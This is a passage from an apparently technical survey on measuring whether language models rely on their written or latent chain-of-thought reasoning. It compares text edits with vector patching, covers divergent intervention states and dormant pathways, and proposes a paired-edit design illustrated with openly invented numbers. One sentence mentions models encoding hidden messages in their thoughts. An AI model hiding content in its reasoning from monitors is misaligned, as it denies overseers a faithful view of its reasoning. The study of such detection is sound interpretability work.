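Changing a word and zeroing a vector can't be measured on a common scale. The number of words changed doesn't measure the change in meaning, since replacing "every" with "no" can reverse a conclusion, while a paraphrase can change every word without affecting the meaning. Similarly, the length of a vector edit doesn't measure how much relevant information the edit removed.

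For edits to internal states, researchers can at least measure how unusual the result is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' outputs, uses the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

where $a$ is the edited state, $\mu$ is the average natural state and $\Sigma$ describes how natural states vary. An edit counts as larger if it moves the state in a direction in which natural states hardly differ.

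The library flags states with a distance above 2 by default. That threshold would suit a single number, but distances grow with the number of dimensions. If GPT-2's 768-dimensional states followed a normal distribution, a typical natural state would have a distance of about $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$, so the library would flag nearly all of them. Comparing an edited state's distance with the range of natural states' distances would be more informative, but the scale still has no counterpart for written text. An experimenter could measure how a text edit changes the model's internal states, but the edit changes them at many layers and positions, whereas a latent edit may replace a single vector.

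Disturbances that move a latent state by the same distance may not be comparable even between two latent methods. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) found that CODI's states converge over successive steps while Coconut's move apart, so a disturbance of the same size might fade in CODI and grow in Coconut. Later loops in recurrent-depth models also shrink some disturbances before they can affect the answer.

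Small differences in the size of an edit can also affect the result. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an experiment in which adding noise to the prompt hid a fact from a model, but slightly weaker noise let the model recover the right completion. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates include interactions between components, and that these interactions grow as the patched state moves further from the original. The result of a large edit is therefore harder to attribute to one step.

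An experimenter can match two edits by source instead of length. In both formats, the experimenter can replace a step with the one the same model produced for a question with one number changed. The edits may still differ in size, but each reflects a difference that occurs in the model's normal reasoning.

### Disruption

An edit can change an answer by disrupting the model, without showing anything about how the model normally reaches its answers. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) examines how often interventions produce states that a model would never produce on its own.

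Parts of two natural states can combine into an unnatural one. Suppose that all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues tested three common intervention methods on real networks. With each method, the edited states differed from natural states more than natural states differed from one another.

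Such a difference can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies a state $h$ by a matrix $W$, and an edit adds a vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

and the layer's output stays the same. The edit causes trouble when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural states leave inactive in that context.

Grant and colleagues built a network of three units that chooses class A when the units' total is above zero. Natural A states activate either of the first two units, and natural B states activate none. The researchers took a B state and added the average difference between A and B states. The network then chose A with a score of 0.5, the same as some natural A states get, but the whole score came from the third unit, which no natural state activates.

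This problem affects even tests that look for one specific new answer. If a patched vector makes a model answer 27 instead of 24, random damage is an unlikely explanation, but the model could still have reached 27 through a pathway it never uses in normal reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* reports that one group showed that patches can succeed through such dormant pathways, and that another group disputed how common this is in practice.

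Text edits carry less of this risk because a sentence with a mistake is still ordinary text. But a written step can still be out of place in its context, as some of the sentences Macar and colleagues wrote by hand may have been.

Edits also differ in how much they change. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Zeroing a state in this run may remove the landmark, the language of the sentence and the fact that it concerns a location. Patching in a state from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. Changing 8 to 9 in a written step is similarly narrow, while zeroing a latent thought removes everything the vector carries. A higher flip rate for the zeroed thought could therefore come from losing something other than the 8.

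The choice of edit can affect the conclusion even within a single format. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the corruption method or the measure could change the results in ordinary language models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one of Jin and colleagues' CODI models, edits that used zeros as the replacement changed almost a hundred times as many answers as edits that used averages. This difference came from the replacement alone, and it is larger than many of the differences between formats.

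Grant and colleagues also tried to make interventions more natural. They trained the editing procedure to produce states close to the average of natural states with the intended values. On a Llama-based model, this reduced the divergence from natural states without making the intervention less accurate. They caution that reducing divergence lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but does not eliminate it, and they have no general method for identifying cases where divergence is harmful.

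### What a model does without its reasoning

The effect of removing reasoning depends on how well the model can answer without it. An ordinary chat model has had plenty of training in answering directly, so it often still has a workable way to answer when its written steps are deleted. A Coconut model gets little such training, which may be why the GPT-2 version that Aswal and colleagues tested on arithmetic did worse without its latent thoughts than a model trained to answer directly.

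A large drop in the latent model's accuracy when its reasoning is removed could be due to unfamiliar input, while a small drop in the text model's accuracy could mean that it answers well without written steps. Neither drop would show how much the model uses its reasoning when the reasoning is present. The problem comes from training and not from the format itself, because a model fine-tuned only on written solutions may be just as unprepared for an empty chain.

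Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, propose a shared scale on which to judge different latent methods. They take a written solution and compare the model's predictions for its last tokens in three conditions, with the earlier written reasoning in place, with a thought $\mathbf{T}$ in its place, and with nothing in its place. If $\mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{T})$ is the average divergence from the predictions with written reasoning, and $\varnothing$ stands for nothing, the recovered reasoning is

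$$R(\mathbf{T}) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{T})}{\mathrm{KL}(\varnothing)}$$

Written reasoning scores 1 and no reasoning scores 0. Two controls, a random vector and the thought from another question, are also scored so that a thought gets no credit merely for filling a position. On GSM8K, CODI and SIM-CoT recovered most of the written reasoning's effect and beat both controls. CoLaR did not pass the test. Three methods that feed continuous vectors to a model without special training recovered little, and did about as well with another question's thought.

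This score is clearly better than comparing accuracy, but it can't settle whether text or latent reasoning matters more. Text scores 1 by definition, even if the model barely uses it. The score also depends on how much removing the reasoning disrupts the model. Suppose a thought's divergence is 0.8. If removing the reasoning gives a divergence of 1, the thought scores 0.2. If the empty input also disrupts the model and raises that divergence to 4, the same thought scores 0.8.

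The scale also ranks SIM-CoT and CODI differently from an earlier test. Seddik and Fard found that SIM-CoT's step-by-step supervision reduced the gain in recovered reasoning over the controls, relative to CODI. Cui and colleagues found that noise reduced SIM-CoT's accuracy on GSM8K to below CODI's on both base models, which suggests that SIM-CoT relies on its thoughts at least as much as CODI does. Both results can be right, because a thought can be essential to a model's answer without having the same effect as the written steps.

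### What a latent paraphrase would be

A paraphrase is a useful baseline for written steps because it changes a step's wording but keeps its content. If paraphrasing a step changes as many answers as inserting a mistake does, the mistake's content can't explain the changes. A latent test needs the same baseline, but Seddik and Fard report that there is no measure yet of whether thoughts stay the same when only the wording changes.

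By their definition of an ideal thought, two completed outputs should share a thought exactly when they have the same meaning. In their example, "13 is prime because no integer from 2 to 12 divides it" and "13 has no divisors other than 1 and itself" should produce the same thought. A latent paraphrase could not exist under this definition, because any different vector would mean something different. Real thoughts are unlikely to have only one vector per meaning, so an experimenter has to find changes to the vector that preserve its meaning.

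One candidate for a latent paraphrase is a vector from another problem with the same intermediate value, such as the averages that Cywinski and colleagues used. An experimenter can define the content of this vector without looking at the model's answer, but must know which value the vector holds, and the replacement preserves only that value. The closest text edit would replace 3 + 5 = 8 with 2 + 6 = 8, which isn't really a paraphrase either, because it keeps the result but contradicts the question.

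Averaging the natural vectors for 8 could also produce a vector unlike any of them. If they formed a ring, for example, their average would lie in the empty middle. Using one natural vector at a time would avoid this, but each would also carry other details of the problem it came from.

Another candidate is an edit outside the loss-sensitive directions that Aswal and colleagues identified. If the columns of $B$ span those directions, any vector $u$ gives an edit

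$$h' = h + (I - BB^\top)u$$

that leaves the sensitive part of the thought $h$ unchanged. An experimenter can choose its length freely, which makes it a good control for the size of an edit. As a paraphrase, though, it is circular. Aswal and colleagues selected the directions by their effect on the answer, so leaving them alone protects the answer almost by design. The edit might erase the 8 completely if the model wasn't using it.

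The protection is also incomplete, because the chosen directions account for only 95% of the gradients' squared size and a gradient describes only small changes. Grant and colleagues count a change as harmless to the output only if it has no effect on any of the states considered. They use the term "dormant behavioural changes" for edits that have no effect in one context but change the answer in another.

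The best replacement is probably a thought that the model itself produces when given a reworded question. The team problem could become a question about a club that starts with 3 founders. Then 5 more people join, and after that every member brings 2 friends. A reader can confirm that both questions require the same calculation without knowing what any vector contains. The same procedure works for written steps.

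It still has to be the right step, because the model might store the 8 at a different position for the club question. The model might also fail to solve that question, so an experimenter should use only questions that it solves in both wordings. This edit also can't replace paraphrase as a test for hidden messages, because a model that encodes something in its thoughts unrelated to the wording could encode the same thing for the reworded question.

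### Paired edits in one model

The fairest comparison available would use one model that can answer directly, after written steps, or after continuous thoughts, like the one Cywinski and colleagues trained. It would include only questions that the model gets wrong when it answers directly but right in both other modes. On these questions, both forms of reasoning affect the result, and the model's original answers after reasoning are all correct, so any change is from a right answer to a wrong one.

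Each question then needs two donors with the same new wording. For the team problem, one club question keeps the original numbers, so its first reasoning step ends in 8. The other has 6 people joining instead of 5, so its first step ends in 9. In the written mode, the experimenter replaces the team problem's first step with the step from either club question and deletes what follows. In the latent mode, the experimenter replaces the vector that holds the first result. The model recomputes the later steps in both modes, and neither replacement contains the final answer.

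Both edits bring in the club wording, and both put a step from one run into another. They differ only in the number. The score for each format is the difference in flip rates,

$$\Delta = F_{\text{changed}} - F_{\text{preserved}}$$

Jin and colleagues made a similar comparison between edits to the question that change the answer and edits that preserve it. Here the question stays the same and the edits apply to the reasoning, which makes it possible to locate the effect.

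The following numbers are invented. They assume 200 suitable questions.

| Format | Answers changed by the content-changing edit | Answers changed by the content-preserving edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Continuous thoughts | 70% | 55% | 15 points |

Changing the number flips the answer in 70% of cases for latent thoughts and 60% for written steps, but the difference attributable to the number is more than three times as large for written steps. Most of the latent flips also occur when the number stays the same, because they come from putting an unfamiliar vector into the run. An experimenter who used only the content-changing edit would therefore wrongly conclude that the model relies more on its latent thoughts than on its written steps.

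The difference needs some care as well. If disruption already changes 55% of latent answers, the content can change at most the other 45%. Assuming that disruption and content act independently, the share of otherwise undisturbed answers that the content changes is

$$c = \frac{F_{\text{changed}} - F_{\text{preserved}}}{1 - F_{\text{preserved}}}$$

This gives $0.50/0.90 \approx 56\%$ for written steps and $0.15/0.45 \approx 33\%$ for thoughts. The ranking stays the same, but the gap is narrower. If the two calculations ranked the formats differently, the experiment would not support either ranking.

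Because both edits apply to the same questions, the uncertainty depends on how many answers change under only one of them. Suppose 50 answers in the latent mode change only with the new number and 20 change only with the old one. The rates of change then differ by $(50 - 20)/200 = 15$ points, with a 95% margin of about 8 points. An experimenter should also count how often the answer becomes 27, the result of continuing from 9, to distinguish answers that follow the new number from other changes.

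The main practical problem is finding enough questions. On GSM8K, Cywinski and colleagues' model scored only 4.88 points higher with continuous thoughts than when answering directly. It must therefore solve at least about 64 questions with thoughts that it misses without them, but it may not solve all of those with written steps. Learning to answer directly also seems to weaken a model's use of its thoughts, so the result might not apply to a model trained only for latent reasoning. The design doesn't yet extend to recurrent-depth models, because later loops can undo a patch and nobody has successfully patched an intermediate number in such a model.

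### What a flip rate near zero can show

Simple flip rates may still be enough when a model ignores its thoughts completely. Disruption, large edits and unfamiliar inputs usually add answer changes, so they can't explain the result if an experimenter replaces every thought with noise and no answer changes. Rescaling for chance also leaves a flip rate of zero at zero. Jin and colleagues' Coconut model on ProsQA was such a case at epoch 48. The noise test shows that the thoughts' content was not needed for those answers, and this conclusion doesn't require a common scale for text and vectors.

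This is a good reason to keep running simple tests. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise consider all-or-nothing measures suitable for confirming a specific hypothesis, though they recommend continuous ones for exploring what a component does. A result of zero also justifies skipping the more demanding paired comparison on the same questions.

But the thoughts may still influence an answer that never changes. Redundancy can hide their contribution, and a flip rate doesn't measure loss of confidence. At the same epoch, Jin and colleagues measured how much noise reduced the lead of the model's preferred answer on selected groups of questions. The median reductions were 0.13 to 0.25 in log-probability, which divides the odds by about 1.1 to 1.3. The influence was small but not zero, although some of it may have been disruption from the noise.

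The number of questions limits the conclusion too. If none of 500 answers changes, the true rate could still be about 0.6%. Dormant effects might also appear on questions outside the test set.

Simple flip rates are much less useful once they rise above zero. A 10% rate could come from a model that relies on its thoughts for a tenth of the questions, or from one that never uses their content but sometimes fails when it receives an unfamiliar vector. Comparing that rate with a 30% rate for written steps doesn't show which explanation is right, but testing a content-preserving edit in each format could.
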